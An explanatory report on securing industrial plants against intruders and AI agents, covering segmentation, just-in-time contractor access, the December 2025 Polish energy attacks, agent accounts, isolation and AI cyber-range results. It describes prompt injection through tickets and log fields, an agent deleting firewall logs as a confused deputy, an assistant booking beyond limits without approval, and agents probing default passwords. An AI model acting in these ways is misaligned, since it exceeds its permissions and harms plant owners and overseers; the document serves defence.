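Working in stages can limit the cost. In SANS's "crawl, walk, run" approach, a plant goes from no segmentation to zones and conduits, and only then to microsegmentation. The organisation that CISA describes as using alert-only mode also began with broad divisions, such as users and servers. It used its existing network equipment and replaced parts only where necessary.

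The owner can also build only part of the design, for example if the example plant can afford just one firewall with a protocol filter. The safety equipment needs no connection to other zones, so it can stay separate without a firewall. The owner could give cell A and the engineering workstation a firewall port each and leave the historian and the other three cells together on a third. The workstation could open connections to every cell, but no cell could open one to the workstation. The historian could read from cell A but not write to it.

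An intruder on the pallet wrapper's HMI could then disrupt 15 PLCs, compared with 5 in the full design and 20 in an undivided plant. None of the 15 would control the flammable solvent. The owner could later separate the other three cells with VLANs on the existing switches, one at a time, during planned shutdowns.

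## Access by identity for contractors, remote users and AI agents

Firewall rules identify machines, so they can let the engineering workstation program a PLC during scheduled work but can't check who is using the workstation. When a contractor connects from another city to repair equipment, the owner also has to decide who may connect, from which computer, for which job and for how long.

### A whole subnet or one session

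Some owners give a contractor a VPN account that puts the contractor's laptop on a subnet, a block of network addresses, as if someone had plugged it in at the plant. The maker of the example plant's pallet wrapper needs to reach only one PLC in cell D, perhaps four times a year. If the plant gave the maker this kind of account and had no divisions inside OT, the maker's laptop could connect to all 31 OT machines at any hour, including the historian and both safety controllers.

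Just-in-time access grants permission for one task and a limited time, then withdraws it automatically. Operators often use it to confine remote vendors to scheduled maintenance windows, according to CISA's April 2026 guidance on OT.

Multiplying the number of OT machines the contractor can reach by the hours of access gives a rough comparison. The VPN account comes to 271,560 machine-hours a year (31 machines × 8,760 hours). Four two-hour sessions that each reach the engineering workstation and one PLC come to 16 (2 machines × 8 hours).

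These figures measure only the opportunity for harm. The agents in PLCBench had at most an hour to push a process into a harmful state, so a two-hour session is long enough to disrupt the pallet wrapper. But the session gives no access to the other 19 PLCs, and a password stolen in March is of little use before the next visit in June.

### A repair from request to expiry

Suppose the wrapper keeps stopping. An engineer at the maker requests two hours of access on Tuesday afternoon to read the motor current and change one delay setting. The request names the engineer, the laptop, the PLC and the work order. The plant's production supervisor confirms that the wrapper has a fault, then phones the engineer on the number in the contract, because an intruder could have put a false number in the request. The call helps only if the engineer answers it on a device other than that laptop, which an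 intruder might control.

On Tuesday the engineer logs in with a password and a security key, a small device that answers a challenge from the login server when its owner touches it. This login is phishing-resistant because the answer is valid only for the web address that issued the challenge. A fake login page can immediately relay a password or six-digit code to the real site, but the real site would reject an answer made for the fake page's address. The server also checks that the connection comes from the laptop named in the request.

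The login opens a session on the jump host and, through it, on the engineering workstation. The laptop receives a picture of the workstation's screen and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements, so it has no direct connection to any PLC. For two hours, the firewall lets the workstation connect to the wrapper's PLC by Modbus and to no other PLC. A protocol filter lets the workstation read the motor current and write to the one register that holds the delay.

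Meanwhile the jump host records the session. CISA advises owners to send such records out of the OT network over a link that doesn't allow control of that network from outside. At the end of the two hours, the jump host closes the session and the firewall drops the connection. The owner should test that the firewall does this, because some firewalls apply a changed rule only to new connections.

The table shows what an AI agent could do at each step if it had only the engineer's password, if it controlled the laptop before login, or if it controlled the session after login.

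| Step | Password only | Laptop, before login | Live session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request | File a false request, if the form needs only a password | File one that imitates the engineer's earlier requests | No request needed |
| Approval | Hope that nobody phones the engineer | Answer the supervisor's emails, but not the phone | No approval needed |
| Login | Nothing without the key and the laptop | Nothing, unless the engineer touches the key for it by mistake | Already past it |
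| Jump host | Nothing | Reach the login page | Use any program the session offers |
| One PLC, one protocol | Nothing | Nothing | Send any command the filter allows |
| Recording | Leave failed logins in the log | Leave failed logins in the log | Act before anyone reviews the recording, but not erase it |
| Expiry | Try again before the next visit | Wait for the next visit | Lose the connection, but leave its changes in the PLC |

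The security key and the laptop check make a stolen password nearly useless. They do much less against an agent on the laptop, which can wait until the engineer logs in and then use the session. The jump host receives the same keystrokes whether a person or a program produces them. The engineer may also have handed the repair to an agent on purpose, in which case the agent starts in the right-hand column. The limits on the PLC, the protocol and the register matter most here because they still apply after login.

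Expiry doesn't undo changes already made, so if an agent set the delay to a harmful value, the wrapper will still use that value on Wednesday. Staff should compare the PLC's program and settings with the last good backup before they restart production. They should also look for new files on the workstation, although its allowlist should stop an unapproved program from starting.

### PLCs that recognise no users

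All these checks happen before a message reaches the PLC. The PLC can't repeat them because a Modbus message contains no user name. The login therefore protects the PLC only if every route to it passes through the jump host, and the owner needs firewalls and physical inspection to ensure this.

A connection that a firewall permits works for an intruder as well as for the engineer. CISA strongly recommends jump hosts, both to add user authentication to old networks and to enforce segmentation.

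A newer PLC can authenticate users itself, which moves the login much closer to the process. But an intruder who knows the default password, which the manufacturer sets on every unit, can also log in.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged control equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms in Poland and also attacked a manufacturer and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. CERT Polska, one of the country's three national incident response teams, published the first detailed account in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid operators lost contact with them. The attackers could probably have interrupted generation too, although losing all 30 sites would not have destabilized the Polish grid.

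Each farm used one device as both its firewall and its VPN gateway. The login page was open to the internet and required no second factor. The attackers later reset these devices, which erased the logs, so CERT Polska could not say exactly how they got in. Some devices had contained serious flaws for long periods. Companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to several farms.

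Many of the farms had divided their networks into VLANs. The VLANs gave no protection because the attackers had administrator rights on the device that enforced them and could use or create an account with access to every part of the network.

Inside the farms, the attackers relied heavily on default passwords. These let them into the remote terminal units that connect a farm to its grid operator, some of the HMIs, the protection relays in two cases, and the serial-cable converters that every farm had. Where an HMI's administrator password was not the default, they tried to break it and failed, and the HMI was not damaged. Real incidents seldom allow such a direct comparison between default and non-default passwords, though CERT Polska doesn't say how many HMIs had a non-default one.

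Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reports that the US responded with similar advice to change default passwords immediately and to require integrators and suppliers to do so in future.

The destruction appears to have been partly automated. It went through the addresses in order, and if it failed at one, it did not try later ones in that part of the network. An AI agent would probably have tried the next device, so some equipment may have survived only because the attackers' script was crude. CERT Polska found that a language model had probably written the function that overwrote files at the manufacturer. The function was apparently meant to save time, but it was slower than overwriting the files completely.

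At the large heat and power plant, the attackers again used VPN accounts without a second factor. The VPN's web page had shortcuts to the jump hosts, some with a saved user name and password, so one weak login opened both the VPN and the jump host. The attackers then moved between machines with the remote desktop tool that employees used. When they tried to erase the plant's computers, security software stopped the damage on more than 100 machines where the malware had already started. Signs of an intruder went back to March, but CERT Polska couldn't confirm that these came from the same attackers.

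CERT Polska (2026) disclosed another victim in August, after an investigation of more than three months. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the attackers went from a wind farm to a smaller heat and power plant, which serves about 50,000 residents, through a private mobile network that a grid operator ran for its remote equipment. The network let any connected device contact any other, including a WAGO controller at the heat plant that still had its default administrator password. The attackers did not need an exploit like the one Forescout adapted with Claude.

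That controller could connect to the plant's control systems. The attackers stopped three Siemens PLCs, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. The operators reloaded the PLCs from backups, and no customer lost heat or power. The attackers had also failed twice to log in to the plant's firewall, but they were already behind it through the WAGO controller.

Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant that day, and the staff at first blamed them for the stoppage. With individual accounts and recorded sessions, the staff might have cleared the contractors much sooner. The staff also began the recovery while the attackers were still in the network.

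CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack through a private mobile network, but found the same permissive settings at other Polish organisations. It recommends blocking connections between devices on such a network unless the work requires them. It also advises owners to treat the network like the internet if they can't verify its security.

### Zero trust and its exceptions in OT

A connection from the private mobile network looked trustworthy because of where it came from, but under zero trust, a connection's origin is not a reason to trust it. In its April guidance, CISA bases access on identity, context and risk instead, and tells owners to assume an intruder is already inside. But CISA and its co-authors consider it neither reasonable nor feasible to apply office-style zero trust to OT wholesale.

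Their firmest exception is for emergencies. An operator who has to shut a valve can't wait for a failed login server to recover. CISA suggests "break-glass" accounts, which give brief, strictly audited emergency access. For the solvent heater in cell A, the owner could keep the account's password in a sealed envelope in the control room and make it work only at the HMI's own keyboard. An AI agent that searched files and mailboxes would then not find the password, and couldn't use it remotely if it did.

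Where an old device can't support individual logins, CISA accepts other protections, such as segmentation, broad roles, physical locks and separate monitoring. Operators on the same shift may share an account if the owner controls who enters the room and has a procedure for people who leave the company. A password vault can store the shared password and change it regularly.

CISA recommends a second authentication factor wherever feasible, even if only at the jump host. It also recommends one for all privileged access from outside OT and for changes to the programs of critical systems. In many plants, physical presence already serves as a second factor, which would be hard for a remote agent to supply.

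Just-in-time access also must not delay urgent work. CISA warns that slow approvals can drive people to set up unofficial systems. In a small utility, that might be another cellular modem in a cabinet.

The guidance also recommends separate login systems for IT and OT, because a shared directory can let an intruder or an AI agent move between the two networks.

### Giving an agent its own account

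A shared account may be tolerable for five operators in one control room, but it is a poor choice for an AI agent because nobody could tell from the log whether a person or the agent had changed a set point.

Two sets of international guidance deal with agents as authorised users. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other agencies, covers AI in industrial plants. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, covers agents more generally.

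Suppose the example plant adds an agent that investigates faults. The agent should have its own cryptographic key, so that if it misbehaves, the owner can revoke the key without locking out an engineer. It should also have an entry in a register that lists its permitted role. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want systems to refuse any agent or key that isn't on the register. They also want permissions checked at each request, because an agent checked only at start-up can keep rights it should have lost. CISA's principles add that logs should distinguish the AI from people and ordinary machines.

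The agent can study the PLCs without connecting to them. CISA prefers designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no persistent inbound access. The replica historian in the DMZ already works this way, so the agent can compare a year of motor currents without sending any messages into OT. The replica's data would be a few minutes old, which hardly matters for finding faults but would rule out using the agent to control the process.

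A gateway then limits what the agent can do with this data. The gateway is a program that holds the connections to databases and other tools, so that the agent doesn't have to. The agent asks for a tool by name, and the gateway checks the request against a list before it carries it out. The fault-finding agent might have these tools:

| Tool | What the gateway does | Who approves |
| --- | --- | --- |
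| Read process history | Queries the replica historian | Nobody |
| Read tickets | Returns tickets for the machine under investigation | Nobody |
| Draft a work order | Saves a draft in the office system | A maintenance planner, before issuing it |
| Propose a set point | Displays the machine, the old and new values, and the reason | An operator, who enters the value at the HMI |
| Anything else | Refuses and logs the request | – |

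In this design, the gateway can't write to a PLC, and the HMI's usual limits on values still apply. An owner who wants the gateway to send approved values would have to open a new connection into OT. CISA wants such connections to go through the existing DMZ or jump host, and people to be involved wherever AI actively controls equipment. Each approval should then cover one exact command, so if an operator approves 800 for register 40 and the agent sends 950, the gateway should reject the command.

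Operators also need time to check what they approve. If the agent makes 60 proposals in a shift and each takes two minutes to check, checking them all takes two hours, and the operator will probably start approving them unread. System designers have to decide which actions need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say the agent must not decide this for itself.

The two documents differ on how much an agent may do. The December 2025 principles allow for AI that updates control logic if people can intervene, though they warn that trouble may escalate before operators notice. They also say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The May 2026 guidance restricts agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which seems to exclude most writes to a PLC, even with approval. For equipment like the solvent heater, the stricter limit is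 better. An agent that only reads data and proposes changes may provide most of the benefit.

### An agent as a path between zones

Suppose the owner skips the gateway and lets one agent read maintenance tickets in the office and write to the PLCs. This adds only two firewall rules, one for each connection. But if anyone at the 200 office machines can open a ticket, and the agent can write to all 20 PLCs, the agent creates 4,000 indirect paths from office machines to PLCs (200 × 20). The agent is now a conduit, although it may not appear as one on the zone map.

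A historian can also connect two zones, but it only copies numbers. An intruder would usually need a software flaw or a password to make it do anything else. A language model receives its instructions and the text of a ticket through the same channel, which leaves it open to prompt injection. For example, a ticket about a label printer could include a request for the maintenance agent to raise the heater's set point before closing the job. If the agent complied, the firewall rules would allow both of its connections.

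Logs can carry hostile text too. When someone tries to log in with an invented user name, many systems record that name. An outsider could put an instruction there, and an agent that later reviewed the log would read it even though the system had refused the login.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar misuse by an insider. The insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider's do not. Security specialists call this a confused deputy, a trusted program that uses its own powers on behalf of someone who lacks them.

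In another of their scenarios, an agent handles customer support tickets and uses a scheduling component from another company. An attacker compromises the component and uses permissions the agent received at start-up to access account functions. Poor segmentation then lets the attacker reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. In the example plant, each cell might have its own agent, and these agents would need boundaries between them just as the PLCs do.

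Filters can catch some hostile text, but the guidance presents input controls as only a partial remedy. It is safer to have separate agents read and act. One agent in the office could read tickets and fill in a form with a machine number from 1 to 20 and a measurement from a fixed list. Another agent, with access to plant data, would receive only the form. A sentence about the heater wouldn't fit in either field. Hostile text could still make the first agent choose the wrong machine, so a person would need to check the form against the original ticket before any write.

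Read-only access needs limits too. An agent that can read plant data and send email is an outbound conduit, and hostile text could cause it to email a year of process records to a stranger. The fault-finding agent therefore has no email tool.

### Practices written for AI developers

NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the October document written with NSA and CISA, is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the agencies say it may also apply to organisations that deploy them. The first eight practices concern technical controls, and most are fairly easy to apply in a plant. The right-hand column shows how they apply to an agent that investigates faults in cell D.

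| Practice | In the example plant |
| --- | --- |
| 1.1 Limit access to what the task needs | Provide tickets and process history for cell D only |
| 1.2 Use single-use machines where possible and limit contact between agents | Start each job on a new virtual machine and delete it afterwards |
| 1.3 Tell the agent its task and its limits | Name cell D in the instructions and rule out the other cells |
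| 1.4 Restrict ways to persist or communicate without permission | Prevent it from creating accounts, scheduled jobs or saved passwords |
| 1.5 Use a strict list of network connections and a monitored gateway | Offer only the approved tools |
| 1.6 Define responses to likely scenarios and automate them | Suspend its key after three refused requests |
| 1.7 Be able to block or stop the agent quickly | Revoke its key without stopping the process |
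| 1.8 Expect agents to find and exploit wrong settings and flaws | Correct them on every machine it can reach |

Practice 1.4 shows most clearly that NIST and its partners are writing for organizations that hold a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In it, they single out channels through which an agent could copy those weights. A plant that rents access to a model over the internet doesn't hold the weights, so it can concentrate on accounts and scheduled jobs.

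Practice 1.3 is useful but relies on the agent to follow instructions. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user. It reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't reverse it. This happened without an attacker or hostile text. An agent told to keep the pallet wrapper running might also try to get around a limit, so the gateway and the firewall have to enforce the instruction to stay in cell D.

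Practice 1.8 probably requires the biggest change in a plant's habits. Owners tend to assume that authorised users won't try to get into every system they can reach, and an engineer who comes to fix the wrapper usually doesn't. But a capable agent may well try a default password if its first attempt to reach a controller fails. One default password was enough to open the control network at the smaller Polish heat plant, so owners should change all default passwords before giving an agent an account.

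## Detecting a crossing and disconnecting parts of the plant

Suppose an AI agent has taken over the HMI in cell D, the example plant's pallet-wrapping cell, and tries to connect to the solvent heater's PLC in cell A. The firewall blocks the attempt and logs it. If someone sees the log entry soon enough, staff can disconnect cell D before the agent finds another way out.

### What stands out at a boundary

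The HMI in cell D contacts the same five PLCs every day with much the same requests, so a connection to a new address is more suspicious there than on an office laptop, which may contact dozens of new addresses in a day. The rules allow connections between OT zones in only eight of the 42 possible directions, so a single attempt in any of the other 34 is reason enough to call whoever is on shift.

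Traffic inside a cell doesn't pass through the firewall, but a recorder on the switch's mirror port can compare it with the earlier 30-day record. The recorder can flag two machines that have never communicated before, or a new type of command between machines that have, such as a write command from the historian.

An agent without a map of the plant has to try connections to find out what it can reach, and these alerts will probably catch it. The alerts do little against an agent that sends only permitted traffic. If the agent on the HMI changed the wrapper's settings within the allowed values, its messages would look like an operator's.

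Few plants collect the data they would need to detect a crossing. According to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, fewer than 10% of OT networks have monitoring. In 2025, 30% of Dragos's incident response cases began with a hunch that something was wrong, and in most cases nobody had recorded the traffic that could have confirmed an attack. A plant can start with the logs its firewalls already keep. For the US power grid, regulators approved a rule in June 2025 that requires monitoring inside the security perimeter (Cabreza, *The Difference Between Incident & Catastrophe*).

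### The time available

Staff can contain an agent only if they meet this condition:

time to detect + time to decide + time to disconnect < time the agent needs to cross the next boundary

Both sides of the condition are times measured from when the agent starts working on that boundary. The times below are invented, and the agent takes 30 minutes on average to cross the boundary.

| | Staffed control room | Unstaffed site at night | Unstaffed site with automatic cut |
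| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | 2 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Decide | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 0 minutes |
| Disconnect | 5 minutes | 45 minutes | 1 minute |
| Total | 17 minutes | 67 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Chance of finishing before the agent | 57% | 11% | 90% |

At the unstaffed site, an on-call engineer has to wake up, look at the alert and drive out to pull a cable. If the agent always took exactly 30 minutes to get through, the staffed control room would always disconnect in time and the on-call engineer would always be too late. In the last row, the agent instead has the same chance of getting through in each minute that it is still outside, so the chance that it is still outside after t minutes is e^(−t/30). The staffed team is then too late 43% of the time, even though it needs only 17 minutes.

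A switch the engineer can operate from home would cut the 45 minutes to about one and raise the chance at the unstaffed site from 11% to 46%. The switch needs its own network, because an intruder who could reach it might reconnect the link. Segmentation also helps on the other side of the condition, because each connection the owner removes leaves the agent fewer routes to try, and an extra boundary gives staff who miss the first crossing another chance to detect the agent.

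Real response times are much longer than those in the table. In the SANS Institute's *2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025), organisations detected nearly half of their incidents within 24 hours and contained 60% within 48 hours. Zorz's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that detection was slower in the 2026 survey. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026) reports CISA's view that agentic attack tools change the speed and scale of attacks but not the tactics. If so, the same alerts will still work, but staff will have less time to act on them.

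### The order of a planned isolation

In July 2026, six agencies from five countries published a guide to disconnecting vital OT from every other network while keeping it running. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) illustrates this with a fictional electricity company that cuts its links in five steps. The table adapts these steps to the example plant and adds a link to a neighbouring company that supplies the plant's steam.

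| Step | In the example plant | What the plant loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Remote workers' access | End all vendor sessions on the jump host | Repairs from outside |
| 2. Access from the company's own offices | Close the jump host to office staff | Engineers have to walk to the workstation |
| 3. All other links between OT and non-OT networks | Disconnect the DMZ from OT | Office reports and new patches |
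| 4. Lower-priority links to other OT networks | Stop routine data exchange with the steam supplier | Forecasts of steam supply |
| 5. Everything else | Cut the last signals to and from the supplier | Automatic coordination |

The early steps cause little disruption and close the routes that intruders use most. They may also disable an agent already inside, because its language model usually runs in a distant data centre and can't send the next action once the outbound link is cut. However, a script the agent has left on the HMI will keep running. If the agent is in cell D, staff also need to disconnect that cell from the rest of the plant.

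The guide tells owners to set the triggers for each step in advance. They should also decide who can give the order. In the example plant, the shift supervisor could take the first three steps at any hour without asking anyone, while the last two would need the plant manager and a call to the steam supplier. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA now urges organisations to authorise containment in advance. People still make the decision this way, but it takes them less time.

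The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want owners to be able to disconnect the plant physically, which requires OT to share no switches, routers or servers with other networks. They describe VLANs and address lists as minimally effective and acceptable only as interim measures. If a utility with widely spread sites has to use a phone company's lines, they recommend encrypting the traffic with dedicated devices and treating the lines as hostile.

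Staff can also do harm by cutting the wrong link. For example, isolating cell D to contain the agent would block the solvent cell's emergency stop message to the conveyor, if that message travels over the network. At a remote pumping station, the link may be the operator's only way to see the pump and switch it off. And if staff cut the engineering workstation's connection during a program download, the PLC may have no working program. Engineers therefore need to mark such links on the isolation plan and give each one a substitute, such as a dedicated wire or a person at the pump.

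### Running alone and reconnecting

A plant may depend on office services that nobody thinks of as part of production. The guide lists time signals, logins, certificates and backups among the shared services to remove. The plant may also depend on the office network for licences and recipes.

| Service | What happens without it | Local replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time signal | Clocks drift apart, so logs show events in the wrong order | A reference clock inside OT |
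| Logins | Staff may be unable to use the engineering workstation | A separate OT directory and an emergency account |
| Certificates | Encrypted connections fail as certificates expire | A certificate service inside OT |
| Backups | Staff can't restore a damaged PLC | A copy in the plant |
| Software licences | Programming software may not start | A licence that needs no outside server |
| Recipes | Cell A has no temperatures for the next product | Approved copies at the HMI and on paper |

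Some of these losses take weeks to appear. A clock that drifts by one second a day will be 90 seconds off after three months, but a one-hour test would not reveal the drift. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, since a test of one system may miss what it needs from another. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* repeats the guide's advice to keep a paper copy of the plan so that staff can read it if the document server is down.

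The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages owners to prepare to isolate vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services. Supplies may run short sooner, because in a crisis many operators would compete for the same fuel, chemicals and repair staff.

Isolation lets the PLCs keep running the process automatically. If an intruder has altered the PLCs, people may have to work the valves and pumps by hand, as they did in Plymouth, Minnesota. In SANS's 2026 survey of 696 industrial security professionals, only 15% said their sites could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, and 40% didn't know (Hinton, 2026, *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*). In a separate survey that Hinton cites, every security executive who answered expected production to continue.

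We can't infer from the 15% how many plants could meet the three-month target, because a plant that can't run by hand for a weekend might still run automatically in isolation for months. The figure is also based on respondents' own estimates, and seven vendors sponsored the survey. Simpler processes may be easier to run by hand. In a SANS Institute survey of the water sector, 61% of facilities had tested manual operation and confirmed that it worked.

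*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report published on 17 November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, argues that the ability to keep operating during an attack should become a central aim of US policy on AI security. It draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants and makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration on basic security, AI-assisted defence of OT, and resilience during disruption. The report cites the 15% figure in its case for resilience, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026).

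The figure supports that argument whether or not AI agents become common intruders. In the same SANS survey, 72% of incidents involved downtime and 31% involved ransomware. A plant that has practised manual operation would be better off in all of these cases.

Before reconnecting the plant, staff need to know how the agent got in and whether it is still there. At the smaller Polish heat plant, staff began the recovery while the attackers were still in the network. In the example plant, staff would compare every PLC's program and settings with an offline backup, replace any password or key the agent could have read, and install the patches the plant had missed. The guide warns that the computers that scan removable media may also have missed updates, just when staff depend on those media most.

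While the plant is isolated, monitoring tools should regularly try to connect across the gap from both sides and alert staff if an attempt succeeds. When isolation ends, staff can restore one link at a time, starting with the historian's outbound connection and ending with vendor access.

### Whether software should cut the link

The timeline above supports automatic isolation, because removing the human decision and the drive to the site raised the chance of containment from 11% to 90%. If the agent took an average of three minutes to cross instead of 30, automatic isolation would still happen in time in about 37% of cases, while even the staffed control room would almost always be too late.

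But a false alarm would stop real equipment. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, told The IT Nerd that some old systems can't be isolated without serious operational problems. Software that blocked anything new would block the rare emergency stop message from cell A when the plant needed it. An intruder could also set off the alarm on purpose. If the software isolated cell A whenever a connection to it was refused, an agent in cell D could disrupt the solvent heater without reaching it.

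The balance between the cost of false alarms and the damage prevented depends on the link. Suppose the detector raises one false alarm a month, and that ending a vendor's session by mistake costs $500, while stopping cell A by mistake costs $50,000. Suppose also that a real crossing would happen once in ten years and cause $2 million of damage, all of which an automatic cut would prevent.

| | Vendor session | Cell A |
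| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly cost of 12 false alarms | $6,000 | $600,000 |
| Average yearly damage prevented | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Automatic disconnection is easily worthwhile for the vendor session. For cell A it would be worthwhile only with fewer than four false alarms a year, and this calculation leaves out the danger to people if the cut causes an accident. The owner could therefore let software end remote sessions and cut the link between IT and OT, provided tests have shown that the plant can run without them. Once the emergency stop has its own wire, software could also isolate cell D when an alert comes from inside it. The operator should decide whether to isolate cell A.

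### A response agent trained on packet counts

*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, September 2026) tested a more flexible kind of automation on a software replica of a small segmented plant. The replica had two HMIs, one engineering workstation and two PLCs that each controlled a water tank. The intruder, a scripted program, started in the office network and tried to disrupt the tanks. Le and Stadler used trial and error to train a response agent to stop it.

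The response agent couldn't see the intruder directly, but every 30 seconds it received six packet counts: one for traffic between the parts of the network, one for traffic between the office and each of the three supervisory computers, and one for traffic between those computers and each PLC. Simulated staff doing ordinary work also added to these counts. Le and Stadler recorded 40,000 of these 30-second periods, or about 14 days, to learn how an attack affects the counts.

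In each period, the response agent could do nothing, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset restarted the machine with new credentials and a new network address, which removed the intruder's access but could briefly interrupt the process.

Training penalised both the intruder's progress and the resets:

| Event | Cost |
| --- | --- |
| Intruder has taken over a computer | 1.5 per period |
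| Intruder has also learned how that computer controls the PLCs | 3.5 per period |
| Intruder has disrupted a tank | 10 per period |
| Reset of one computer | 2 |
| Reset of one tank process | 3 |
| Reset of everything | 12 |

With these penalties, resetting a tank is worthwhile within a single period if the chance that the intruder has disrupted it is above 30% (3 ÷ 10). That is a very low threshold for stopping a real process. If the penalty for a reset were 9 instead of 3, the threshold would be 90%.

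The best version kept 500 guesses about how far the intruder had got and updated them after each period. It faced three types of intruder on the replica, in 20 trials each. One headed straight for the tanks, another explored first, and the third avoided machines that the defender had just reset. Against each type, the best version had lower total costs than two versions that used only the recent packet counts, and its costs were close to those of a response agent that could see everything the intruder did.

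Total cost combines damage with disruption, so an owner can't tell from the result how often the response agent restarted a healthy machine. Pogorelec's *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (2026) points out that the 500 guesses also rely on a model of how the intruder behaves, which a plant won't have for an unfamiliar AI agent. The 14 days of data were limited too. Le and Stadler would have needed about 100 million measurements to learn how traffic varies with the full state of the network, so they modelled only how it varies with the intruder's current action.

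Le and Stadler acknowledge that they tested one network and a few kinds of attack, treated every action as immediate, and did not yet consider operational safety. Many real PLCs take longer to restart, and some have no password to renew. A new address would also break any firewall rule that refers to the old one, unless the rule changed at the same time.

A related experiment also took lost availability into account. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested response agents on virtual networks with different layouts. The trained agents defended the networks more efficiently than fixed rules did and came closest to the performance of human operators.

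A plant could use part of this work without giving software control of any equipment. Pogorelec suggests a screen that shows operators the estimated probability that an intruder has taken over each machine. This could shorten the ten minutes that operators in the staffed control room spend deciding. A wrong estimate would take some of the operator's attention but would not stop a pump.

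## How AI agents have fared against industrial networks

The containment example used an invented figure of 30 minutes for an agent to cross a boundary. Tests and real incidents now give some idea of what agents can do, although none of the tests closely resembles a working plant. To judge what a result means for segmentation, we need to know where the agent started, what barriers it faced and whether anyone was trying to stop it.

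### Cooling Tower

AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI says its experts arrange the machines, services and flaws so that an attack takes a chain of steps, starting once the intruder has some access to the network. The agent has to complete the whole chain without human help.

One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to The Decoder. An agent has to get through ordinary IT systems before it reaches the control equipment.

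In April 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview never finished Cooling Tower in AISI's tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* says this doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad at attacking OT, because it got stuck on the IT sections. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed at the IT steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported the first completions of Cooling Tower, by a newer version of Mythos Preview.

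| Range | Model | Attempts that finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, early version | None |
| Cooling Tower | GPT-5.5 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |

Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens and expects that a higher limit would have improved the results.

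The ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and an agent faced no penalty for setting off an alert. It could fail a hundred logins and carry on. In the example plant, however, a single forbidden connection attempt would alert the staff.

A range like Cooling Tower also has a way through because its designers put one there. In terms of the network graphs used earlier, it tests whether an agent can follow an existing chain of edges, but it can't measure how often good segmentation would leave no such chain.

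Even so, GPT-5.5's failure contrasts with its results in PLCBench, where it started with a PLC within reach and caused sustained harm in 79% of its runs. The two tests used different equipment and rules, so this is not a controlled comparison. But it suggests that in early 2026, reaching the control system was harder for a good agent than misusing it, and segmentation restricts that access. The newer Mythos Preview shows that reaching the system can quickly become easier for agents.

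### A hardened network with no planted route

Since April, AISI has built harder ranges in consultation with NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately give attackers a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results don't show what the public could get them to do.

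This result is mainly about how agents reach a plant, the stage where Mythos Preview had been stuck in April. One objection to Cooling Tower does not apply here, because no one had laid out a path for the agents to follow.

The agents may have exploited familiar kinds of flaw rather than discovered new ones. A designer who plants no weakness can still leave one by accident, such as an account with too many rights, and real boundaries often fail in the same way. The difference matters to a plant owner because a careful review could find the excessive rights, but nobody can patch a flaw that only the agent knows about.

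If the owner of a network like Zero Energy had tested it with GPT-5.6 Sol, every attack would have failed, and the owner might have concluded that the network was secure. Tests with two later models would have shown that it was not. A passed test is therefore evidence only about that network and that agent, and owners need to repeat it when much stronger agents appear.

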